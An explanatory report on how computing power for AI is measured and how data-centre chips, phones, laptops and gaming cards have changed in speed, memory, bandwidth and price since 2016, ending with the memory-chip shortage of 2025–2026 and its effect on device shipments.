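# The growth of computing power behind recent AI, and what cheap consumer devices can now do

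## How computing power is measured

Computing power is a machine's capacity to do arithmetic, and it is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence. People in the field usually call it "compute". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, and notes that it can also mean the number of calculations a processor can perform, or just the processors. Companies build and run the leading AI models on specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. A phone, laptop or gaming graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic on a much smaller scale.

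Over the past decade, the computing power of AI chips, data centres and consumer devices has grown at very different rates. These rates help determine how much of AI's recent progress came from more computing, what a cheap device can now run or train, and how large the biggest training runs can become by about 2030. Working this out requires a few units of measurement, which must be used carefully because a single chip's specification sheet can list speeds more than a hundred times apart.

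### Models, training and inference

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a very large set of stored numbers called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. A language model handles text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and produces its answers one token at a time.

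Training sets a model's parameters. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the errors, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done during training.

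Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers. The parameters stay fixed, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. This is tiny compared with the computation needed for training, but training is done once, while inference is repeated every time someone asks a question. The computation per question has also risen with "reasoning" models, which produce many more tokens because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

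Some models, called "mixture of experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls these the active parameters. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory has to hold all the model's parameters.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part. The size of a training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s), usually given in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP/s.

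The reference chip for most comparisons is the H100, which the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022. It was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The technical notes in *Peak FLOPS* show how the chip's peak speed follows from its design. The chip has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add blocks of numbers. Working on 16-bit numbers, each core completes 512 multiply-and-add pairs, or 1,024 FLOP, with every tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying the number of cores, the FLOP per tick and the ticks per second gives 989 teraFLOP/s. This figure is calculated rather than measured on a real program, and it assumes that every core has numbers to work on at every tick.

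### Why one chip has several speeds

Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits. A 32-bit number can be very large or very small and still precise to about seven digits, while an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips can multiply them faster. According to NVIDIA (2022), 8-bit numbers on its H100 chip take half the storage of 16-bit numbers and have twice the throughput. The chip offers two kinds of 8-bit number, one that uses more of its bits for precision and one that uses more for range.

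These are the H100's peak speeds in the formats that matter for AI, after NVIDIA's current specification sheet, with the memory that a billion parameters occupy in each:

| Number format | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on general-purpose cores | 67 | 4 GB |
| 32-bit, shortened for the tensor cores | about 495 | 4 GB |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2 GB |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1 GB |

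On the tensor cores, halving the length of the number format doubles the speed. The much bigger jump from the first row to the rest comes from moving the work to these specialised circuits. Developers have learned to train and run models on shorter numbers, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. The industry can therefore hardly repeat this part of the past decade's growth in chip speed.

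A chip's speed means little unless the number format is given, and comparing chips across formats can exaggerate the newer one's advantage. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the H100 was 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, when both used 16-bit numbers, and 6.4 times as fast when the H100 used 8-bit numbers and the A100 used 16-bit numbers.

The same specification sheet can also mislead because it lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit, double the values above. These figures assume "sparsity", meaning that two of every four parameters are zero, in a regular pattern, and the chip skips them rather than doing extra arithmetic. The *H100* page of Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, tells users to halve the figures. Careful surveys also quote these "dense" speeds, which count no skipped zeros.

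### Memory, bandwidth and utilisation

A model has to fit in a chip's memory before the chip's speed matters. The H100 has 80 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB when its parameters are stored as 16-bit numbers, which is too much for one H100, but only 35 GB when they are stored as 4-bit numbers. Storing a trained model's parameters in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it somewhat reduces the model's accuracy. Most home devices have far less memory than an H100, so quantisation often determines whether they can run a model.

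Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, 3.35 trillion for the H100. To produce one token, the chip has to read every active parameter once. The 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 GB in 16-bit numbers, so with a single user the H100 can produce at most about 210 tokens a second. Its peak arithmetic speed of 989 teraFLOP/s would allow about 62,000, at 16 billion FLOP per token. The chip therefore runs at about a third of one per cent of its peak speed and spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory. SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* reports that, in practice, bandwidth tends to limit the phase in which a model writes its answer.

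Data centres get around this by serving many people at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every waiting request. On the figures above, reading and arithmetic would take equal time at roughly 300 simultaneous requests, though this is somewhat idealised because each conversation also takes up memory of its own. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* notes that a chip gives its highest total output when it serves many clients together. Someone running a model at home has no other users to share the reading with, so the speed of the answer depends more on bandwidth than on FLOP/s. FLOP/s still matter for taking in a long prompt, because the chip can process its tokens together.

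Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real computation achieves. It links the speed of chips to the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, an illustrative figure, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days in 16-bit numbers would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20%, they would perform half as many for much the same electricity bill. Chips fall short of their peak when they wait for memory or for data from other chips, or when the software is poorly suited to them.

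Peak speed can mislead, and by how much depends on the task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the tasks of AI agents, systems that carry out a job over many steps, vary widely in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of bandwidth and of memory. To reflect such differences, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the 8-bit speed of the same stock of chips grew 2.6-fold.

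### H100-equivalents

AI chips come in dozens of models, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) applies the same definition to the chips of individual AI developers.

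Epoch uses 8-bit speed because it understands this to be common practice for inference generally and for training at the major laboratories. Other surveys use different formats. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, counts in 16-bit FLOP/s. The choice hardly matters for most chips, because speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 in either format. H100-equivalents have all the weaknesses of peak speed as a measure, so two fleets with the same number of them can differ a good deal in the computing power they deliver.

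### From yearly growth to doubling time

Some sources give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *T* years it has grown by *g* to the power *T*. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Going the other way, *g* = 2^(1/*T*), so a doubling every two years means growth of 1.41x a year. Three rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* serve as examples:

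| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth after five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.43 years, about 5 months | 3,125x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.76 years, about 9 months | 98x |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 7x |

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The middle row covers new chips sold in a quarter, and the total stock of chips can grow at a different rate. The last column shows how quickly small differences in growth rates compound, and errors in those rates compound in the same way. If the slowest series actually grew 1.4x a year instead of 1.49x, it would grow roughly 5-fold in five years instead of 7-fold.

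### The kinds of evidence and why they disagree

Most companies do not publish how many chips they own or how much computing went into a model. The available figures come from several kinds of evidence, each of which measures something slightly different.

Specification sheets and price lists show how much peak performance a dollar buys, but Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* warns that actual performance on a given task can differ substantially. Sales records count chips sold or delivered, which may not be installed and running for some time, whereas site surveys look at the data centres themselves. The sales figures are also estimates, and in most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. Estimates of the computing used in training runs often rely on a guess at chip utilisation, which the developer never disclosed, so any error in that guess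 affects the total.

Scaling experiments, in which researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power, usually measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how useful it is. Speed tests on real devices vary with the software, the number format and the length of the prompt. SemiAnalysis also complains in *About InferenceX* that companies often submit benchmark results from software built for the purpose, which ordinary users would not see in practice.

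Benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks, can rank models well but still measure their rate of improvement poorly when the tasks have leaked into the training data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of leakage barely changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998, but it shifted the index's yearly rate by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. That shift is large compared with the headline fall in price of 0.73 log points a year.

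Reported costs of training on cheap hardware may cover only the last successful run, leaving out failed runs and any data or models that somebody else paid for. Forecasts extend past trends, so they depend on which years the forecaster fits the trend to and on whether money, electricity or chip supply runs short first.

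## Specifications and prices of data-centre chips since 2016

In 2016 NVIDIA launched the P100, a graphics processor adapted for scientific and AI work, at about $5,700. Its successors were the V100, the A100, the H100 and the Blackwell generation, whose main models are the GB200 and GB300. The newest is Rubin, which NVIDIA reports is in full production. NVIDIA sells it in cabinets of 72 as the Vera Rubin NVL72. Over the same years Google has developed its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it uses itself and rents to others.

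The speeds below are dense peaks from the makers' specification sheets. NVIDIA announced Rubin's figures in January 2026. Most of these chips have no list price, so the prices are based on Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid. The prices for the A100, GB200, GB300 and TPU v6e are each chip's performance divided by Epoch's figure for its performance per dollar.

| Chip | Year | Price (2025 dollars) | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
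|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 7,700 | 19 | – | 16 | 0.73 | 250 |
| V100 | 2017 | – | 125 | – | 32 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 13,000 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 32,000 in 2023; 26,000 in 2025 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 37,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 | 8 | 1,200 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 42,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | – | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | 22 | – |
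| TPU v4 | 2021 | – | 275 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | – |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 4,100 (cost to Google) | 918 | 1,836 | 32 | 1.6 | – |
| TPU v7 | 2025 | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | – |

A dash marks a missing figure or a format for which the chip has no matrix circuits. Google has also announced an eighth generation of its chips, but the cloud company Spheron says the inference chip will not be generally available until late 2027.

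### Where the extra speed came from

Peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose about 134-fold from the P100 to the GB300. Part of the gain comes from having more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The P100 has 15.3 billion and the GB300 has 208 billion, 13.6 times as many. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the largest area that current manufacturing machines can print in one piece at 858 square millimetres, and NVIDIA's big chips were already close to that. For Blackwell the company therefore joined two pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece has nearly seven times as many transistors as the P100, mostly because the transistors are smaller.

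That leaves a factor of about ten in speed per transistor. Clock speeds explain little of it, since Epoch AI found no significant change in them across 42 chips. Most of it comes from tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced with the V100. A tensor core processes a whole block of numbers with one instruction, so less of the chip's work is fetching instructions and moving data. The V100 had 38% more transistors than the P100 but was more than six times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

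Lower-precision number formats add to this. Compared with its ordinary 32-bit speed, the average AI chip in Epoch's data was about 8 times as fast on tensor cores with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit numbers and 18 times with 4-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit speed has doubled every 2.3 years, so a 13-fold gain would otherwise have taken more than eight years. These ratios combine the effects of shorter numbers and tensor cores, which cannot be cleanly separated in the data.

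NVIDIA has recently focused most on speeding up arithmetic in the shortest number format. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit numbers for the B200 and 13,500 for its successor, the B300. (Both are sold in groups of eight and are closely related to the GB200 and GB300.) The two chips are equally fast in 8-bit numbers, and the B300 offers faster arithmetic only to buyers who can use 4-bit numbers.

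Chips have also become faster by using more electricity. The GB300 draws 5.6 times as much power as the P100, so its 16-bit speed per watt is only about 24 times as high. Epoch AI gives two figures for the improvement in energy efficiency, roughly 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. The lower figure seems more accurate, because Epoch also reports that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year.

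### What a dollar buys

The most detailed recent estimate of price-performance comes from Epoch AI's study of 24 AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, Epoch added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them in constant dollars. Chips that sold more therefore count for more. Epoch measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long rates the same.

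By this measure, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, while the H100 and the H200, a variant with more memory, accounted for most of the spending. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, which by the end of 2025 accounted for 79% of the spending in Epoch's table. Because the twelve quarters include only one such jump, the average depends considerably on how it is calculated. Using only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year.

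Epoch reports that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

An older study points to slower progress. In 2022 Epoch AI collected launch prices and ordinary 32-bit speeds for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, many of them gaming cards, and fitted trends to the whole set and to parts of it:

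| Chips | Period | Measure of speed | Growth per year | Doubling time (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 graphics chips | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years (2.2–2.7) |
| 26 used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years (1.5–3.1) |
| 57 with the best value in their month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years (2.5–3.5) |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | speed × bits | 49% | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) |

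The intervals are 95% in the first three rows and 90% in the last. The new estimate lies well inside the wide interval for machine-learning chips, so the two estimates do not strictly conflict. Epoch preferred 2.5 years to 2.1 at the time because laboratories had been moving to better chips, which makes the trend steeper even if no chip becomes better value for money.

The estimates differ mainly because they use different number formats. At launch the H100 cost about $34,000, six times the P100's price. It is about seven times as fast on ordinary 32-bit numbers, so a dollar bought only 1.2 times as much speed as it had six years earlier. On 16-bit numbers, with tensor cores, a dollar bought nine times as much. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips puts the gain at 17 times, which matches a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational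 performance per dollar* (2025) still charts the 32-bit measure, with a note that modern training usually relies on faster, less precise formats.

Number format also affects the newer study. Epoch's figures for the GB300 imply that it counts as 3.8 H100s, but its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. Rating the chip by its 4-bit speed would account for the difference, because that speed is three times its 8-bit speed and gives a higher rating even after each is multiplied by its number of bits. Rating the GB300 at 8 bits instead would cut the last quarter's performance per dollar by almost a fifth, and growth between the first and last quarters would fall from 40% to roughly 30% a year. That is close to the long-run trend in the 2022 study and to the 30% a year that Epoch AI reported for leading chips when it launched its hardware database. Performance per dollar is probably growing at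 closer to 30% a year for work in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and 49% for work in 4-bit numbers.

The studies also differ in period and weighting. The 2022 study covers fifteen years and several generations of chips, whereas the newer one covers three years and a single change of generation. The 2022 study counts every chip once, however few people bought it, so a sudden shift in what customers buy does not affect its trend. Weighting by spending captures such shifts, which makes it a better record of what the industry paid for but a weaker basis for predicting what engineers will achieve next.

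### The memory wall

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In its 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI found that 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth both doubled about every four. At those rates, a chip would become 20 times as fast at arithmetic over ten years but only five or six times as fast at reading from memory. As a result, a growing share of the chip's circuits sits idle waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

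The gap is wider when tensor cores are included. Dividing a chip's speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to stay fully busy. For 16-bit numbers, the P100's ratio is about 26. Narahari (2026), in *GPU Compute vs Memory Bandwidth*, calculates 295 for the H100, 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. The H100 therefore needs more than ten times as many simultaneous users as the P100 to reach its peak speed. The 16-bit ratio stopped climbing in 2022 because makers have spent much more on memory.

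The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 141 GB of memory instead of 80. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites an NVIDIA test in which the H200 ran a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, with both chips using 8-bit numbers. The extra bandwidth cannot account for all of that speedup. The extra capacity probably explains the rest, because the model fills 70 GB and leaves an H100 only 10 GB for the conversations it is handling.

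Very large models need many chips working together, so the links between chips also matter. According to Epoch, the bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection inside servers, grew from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. NVIDIA's own link gives an H100 900 GB per second, but it joins only eight chips at full speed in the usual H100 server, compared with 72 in the GB200 and GB300 cabinets.

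### The Inference Performance Index

The Inference Performance Index, which Li proposed in November 2026, takes these differences into account by comparing how much inference chips could do on a fixed set of tasks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index uses one GB300 as its unit, and that one GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s for the work of AI agents. The GB300's 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H100's.

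Agents put heavy demands on memory because each step adds to the text that the model must store and reread at the next step. Capacity also depends heavily on how the chips are connected. On the index, a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon. In a larger group, each chip can hold a smaller share of the model, which leaves more of its memory free for users' conversations.

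Li calculated the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents by applying the index to Epoch's records of chip sales, which showed 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit speed. The average unit of 8-bit speed therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents in that year, presumably because Blackwell cabinets made up more of the stock. Most estimates of the world's computing power miss this improvement because they count H100-equivalents.

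The index is a model of performance, and measurements on real chips vary widely around it. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported a 20-fold lead for the GB300 over the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, a test of agent work. SemiAnalysis measured up to 65 times the H100's performance when both chips used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These are best cases, but SemiAnalysis had already tuned the H100 setup well. All three sources put the advantage far above 2.5 times, which supports Li's claim that FLOP/s understate it, but the size of the correction is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

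Much of the spread comes from differences in how fast users expect answers. In MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark published in November 2026, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens a second, according to Nexithon Technologies. Each user received only about 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first word. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. A seller can truthfully quote either result, so such figures call for caution. So does NVIDIA's claim, based on its own measurements, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding agents.

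### Real speeds, rents and margins

According to *Trends in machine learning hardware*, utilisation in training is typically between 20% and 70%, depending on the model and how the developer divides the work among chips. This range is wider than the difference in performance between some successive generations, so a well-run cluster of older chips can outperform a badly run cluster of newer ones.

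Purchase prices are also only part of the cost. Epoch's spending-weighted study covers the chip or its module, but not the rest of the server, the building, the cooling or the electricity. Many developers rent chips, and rents include all of these plus the cloud company's profit. For chips that nobody could buy, such as the older TPUs, Epoch AI estimated purchase prices from Google's rental prices by assuming a 40% profit margin, so the price-performance figures for those chips are only as reliable as that assumption.

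The seller's margin distorts comparisons between makers most of all. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, in the spending-weighted study, a dollar buys about 2.5 times as much performance on the TPU v6e as on the GB300. If Google sold the TPU v6e for 2.5 times its cost, this advantage would disappear.

Chip prices also depend on factors other than peak arithmetic speed. The H20, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down to satisfy American export rules for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but buyers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. They had few alternatives, and the H20 kept a high memory bandwidth, which peak arithmetic speed does not reflect.

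Epoch AI estimates that components and assembly for the AI chips of four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. It puts that year's AI chip purchases at about $196 billion in its spending-weighted study, which covers a slightly different set of companies. Design, software and profit make up most of the difference, so stronger competition could make computing considerably cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

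## Specifications and prices of phones, laptops and gaming cards since 2016

Phones, laptops and gaming computers can run AI models on a general-purpose processor, a graphics processor or a neural processing unit, which is a part of the chip that does only the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2016 almost no consumer device had a neural processing unit. Apple introduced one, the Neural Engine, in 2017 with the iPhone 8 and iPhone X.

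In phones and most laptops these processors share one pool of memory, so a model has to fit into whatever the operating system and open apps leave free. A gaming card has its own, much faster memory. A model too big for the card's memory can spill over into the computer's main memory, but it then runs far more slowly.

The table below covers four classes of device, plus the Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer for hobbyists and schools. Prices are US launch prices, not adjusted for inflation. Many makers do not publish memory bandwidth, and for their devices the figure is calculated from the memory's speed and bus width.

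| Device | Year | Price | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | AI speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship phone** | | | | | |
| iPhone 7 | 2016 | $649 | 2 | 26 | – |
| iPhone X | 2017 | $999 | 3 | 34 | 0.6 |
| iPhone 12 Pro | 2020 | $999 | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 2026 | $1,199 | 12 (forecast) | about 115 | about 70 |
| **Cheap phone** | | | | | |
| Moto G4 | 2016 | $200 | 2 | 7.5 | – |
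| Moto G Fast | 2020 | $200 | 3 | 15 | – |
| Moto G (2026) | 2025 | $200 | 4 | 17 | – |
| **Small desktop with shared memory** | | | | | |
| Mac mini (still on sale in 2016) | 2014 | $499 | 4 | 26 | – |
| Mac mini, M1 chip | 2020 | $699 | 8 | 68 | 11 |
| Mac mini, M4 chip | 2024 | $599 | 16 | 120 | 38 |
| Mac mini, M6 chip | 2026 | $899 | – | 170 | about 76 |
| **Gaming card** | | | | | |
| GTX 1080 | 2016 | $599 | 8 | 320 | 8.9 (32-bit) |
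| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 10 | 760 | 238 (8-bit) |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 32 | 1,792 | 838 (8-bit) |
| **Raspberry Pi** | | | | | |
| Pi 3 | 2016 | $35 | 1 | 3.6 | – |
| Pi 4 | 2019 | $45 | 2 | 13 | – |
| Pi 5 | 2023 | $60 | 4 | 17 | – |

According to Apple (2026), the A20 Pro chip in the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro and twice the AI processing power. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* lists the A19 Pro at 76.8 GB per second and about 35 trillion operations per second, which implies roughly 115 GB per second and 70 trillion operations per second for the A20 Pro. Apple does not publish the memory of its phones, so the 12 GB figure is a forecast from *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by IDC, a market-research company that tracks sales of phones and PCs. The M6's AI speed is double the figure Apple gave for the M4, because Apple doubled the number of Neural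 Engine cores in the M6 too.

### Memory grew more slowly than speed

The RTX 5090 is about 12 times as fast as the GTX 1080 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it has only 4 times the memory and 5.6 times the bandwidth. It cost more than three times as much at launch, so a thousand dollars bought about 13 GB of gaming-card memory in 2016 and 16 GB in 2025. Gaming cards can now hold larger models mostly because people are paying more for the card and storing each parameter in fewer bits.

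Memory grew least in cheap phones. Motorola's $200 phone went from 2 GB to 4 GB in almost ten years, although inflation reduced its real price by roughly a quarter. An 8-billion-parameter model stored as 4-bit numbers would fill all 4 GB, leaving no room for the operating system. The iPhone's memory probably grew sixfold over the decade, while its price nearly doubled.

Apple's stated speed for the iPhone's Neural Engine rose 58-fold, from 0.6 trillion operations per second in 2017 to 35 trillion in 2023. It stayed near 35 trillion for three generations of chip, the A17 Pro, A18 Pro and A19 Pro, then doubled with the A20 Pro in September 2026. Memory bandwidth also stopped growing for a time, and was the same in the iPhone 12 Pro as in the iPhone X.

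The Neural Engine's plateau somewhat understates the phones' progress because it leaves out gains in the graphics processor. In 2025 Apple added circuits for neural-network arithmetic to the A19 Pro's graphics processor, and MacRumors reports that these made its peak AI speed about four times as high as its predecessor's. Software can use these circuits only if the developer writes it for the graphics processor.

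The A20 Pro's extra bandwidth may matter more than its second engine, since bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes for a single user. Before the launch, MacRumors expected a gain of only about 10%, because the M6 improved by about that much. Apple instead gave the phone its widest connection to memory yet, according to TechSpot. It also moved the memory from the top of the processor to its side, so that the processor can shed heat directly. Phones slow down as they heat up, so peak speed is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Apple says the new phone can sustain up to 40% more performance than the iPhone 17 Pro.

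### What TOPS figures count

Makers usually advertise AI speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The unit resembles the teraFLOP/s, but it also covers arithmetic on whole numbers, which many neural processing units use. The advertised figure is a theoretical maximum, like the peak speeds of data-centre chips.

Many advertisements state a chip's speed without the number format it applies to. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second (TOPS), a figure for 4-bit calculations in which the card skips zeros. Without skipping zeros, the card reaches 1,676 TOPS in 4-bit numbers, 838 in 8-bit numbers and 419 in 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure drops to about 210, about a sixteenth of the advertised speed, if the card keeps its running totals in 32-bit numbers, as training software usually does.

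Comparing speeds measured in different number formats makes it easy to exaggerate progress. The GTX 1080 runs at 8.9 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 is 12 times as fast in the same format, 94 times as fast in 8-bit numbers, and 377 times as fast by its advertised figure, which uses 4-bit numbers and counts skipped zeros. Some of the gain from shorter numbers is real, because people do run models in 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. Skipping zeros helps only with models that someone has specially prepared for it.

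Comparisons between kinds of device have the same problem. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have a neural processing unit with at least 40 TOPS. The RTX 5090's advertised figure is 84 times that, but the ratio is about 21 for 8-bit numbers without skipped zeros.

Apple probably also changed the number format behind its own figures. In autumn 2023 it listed 35 trillion operations per second for the A17 Pro but only 18 trillion for the M3, a larger chip of the same generation. Most likely, Apple counted 8-bit operations for the phone and 16-bit operations for the computer. If so, almost all of the phone's apparent gain that year, from about 17 trillion to 35 trillion, came from the change in format. The doubling in 2026 looks more like a real gain because the number of Neural Engine cores rose from 16 to 32, although the new engine also added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

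### The memory shortage that began in late 2025

Until 2025, buyers could expect each generation of devices to offer more memory for the money. This changed when demand from AI data centres exceeded the supply of memory chips. Phones and PCs mainly use DRAM, the working memory that holds a running model, and NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off.

IDC says the shortage arose because the three biggest manufacturers, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Micron, moved production towards memory for AI servers, which earns them more. Much of this is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits next to a data-centre chip. It uses the same silicon wafers and factory space as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less capacity for phone and laptop memory. IDC forecast that AI orders and long-term supply agreements would take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity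 by December 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

DDR5, the usual DRAM in PCs, more than quadrupled in price in the eight months to July 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% in a year, to 4.5 times their earlier level. Costs were still rising, but by a little over 10% a quarter, down from 50% to 100% in earlier quarters.

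IDC repeatedly had to lower its forecasts. These are its expected changes in the number of devices that makers ship:

| Date of forecast | Phones, 2026 | PCs, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | PCs, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, worst scenario | −5.2% | −8.9% | – | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | −11.3% | +1.9% | about 0% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – | – | – |
| December 2026 | −14% | −13.9% | −12.6% | −11.2% |

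The February figures come from IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), and the August figure comes from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The latest forecast is slightly better for phones in 2026 but much worse for 2027, with no relief until the second half of 2028. Counterpoint Research, another tracking firm, agrees closely on 2026 but expects a fall of only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Neither figure for 2027 deserves much confidence, given how far the earlier forecasts missed.

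The cheapest devices are affected most because their makers have little profit to absorb the cost. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and Popal and colleagues report that this part of the market shrank by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. For phones below $200, GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) gives shipments of 533 million in 2025 and a forecast of 180 million for 2027. The average price of a phone should rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Part of that rise comes from cheap models disappearing rather than from higher prices for the same phone.

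Even the Raspberry Pi became more expensive. In December 2025 its maker raised the price of the 4 GB Pi 5 from $60 to $70 and introduced a 1 GB version for $45. Nearly ten years earlier, the Pi 3 had offered 1 GB for $35.

### What a fixed sum buys compared with a year earlier

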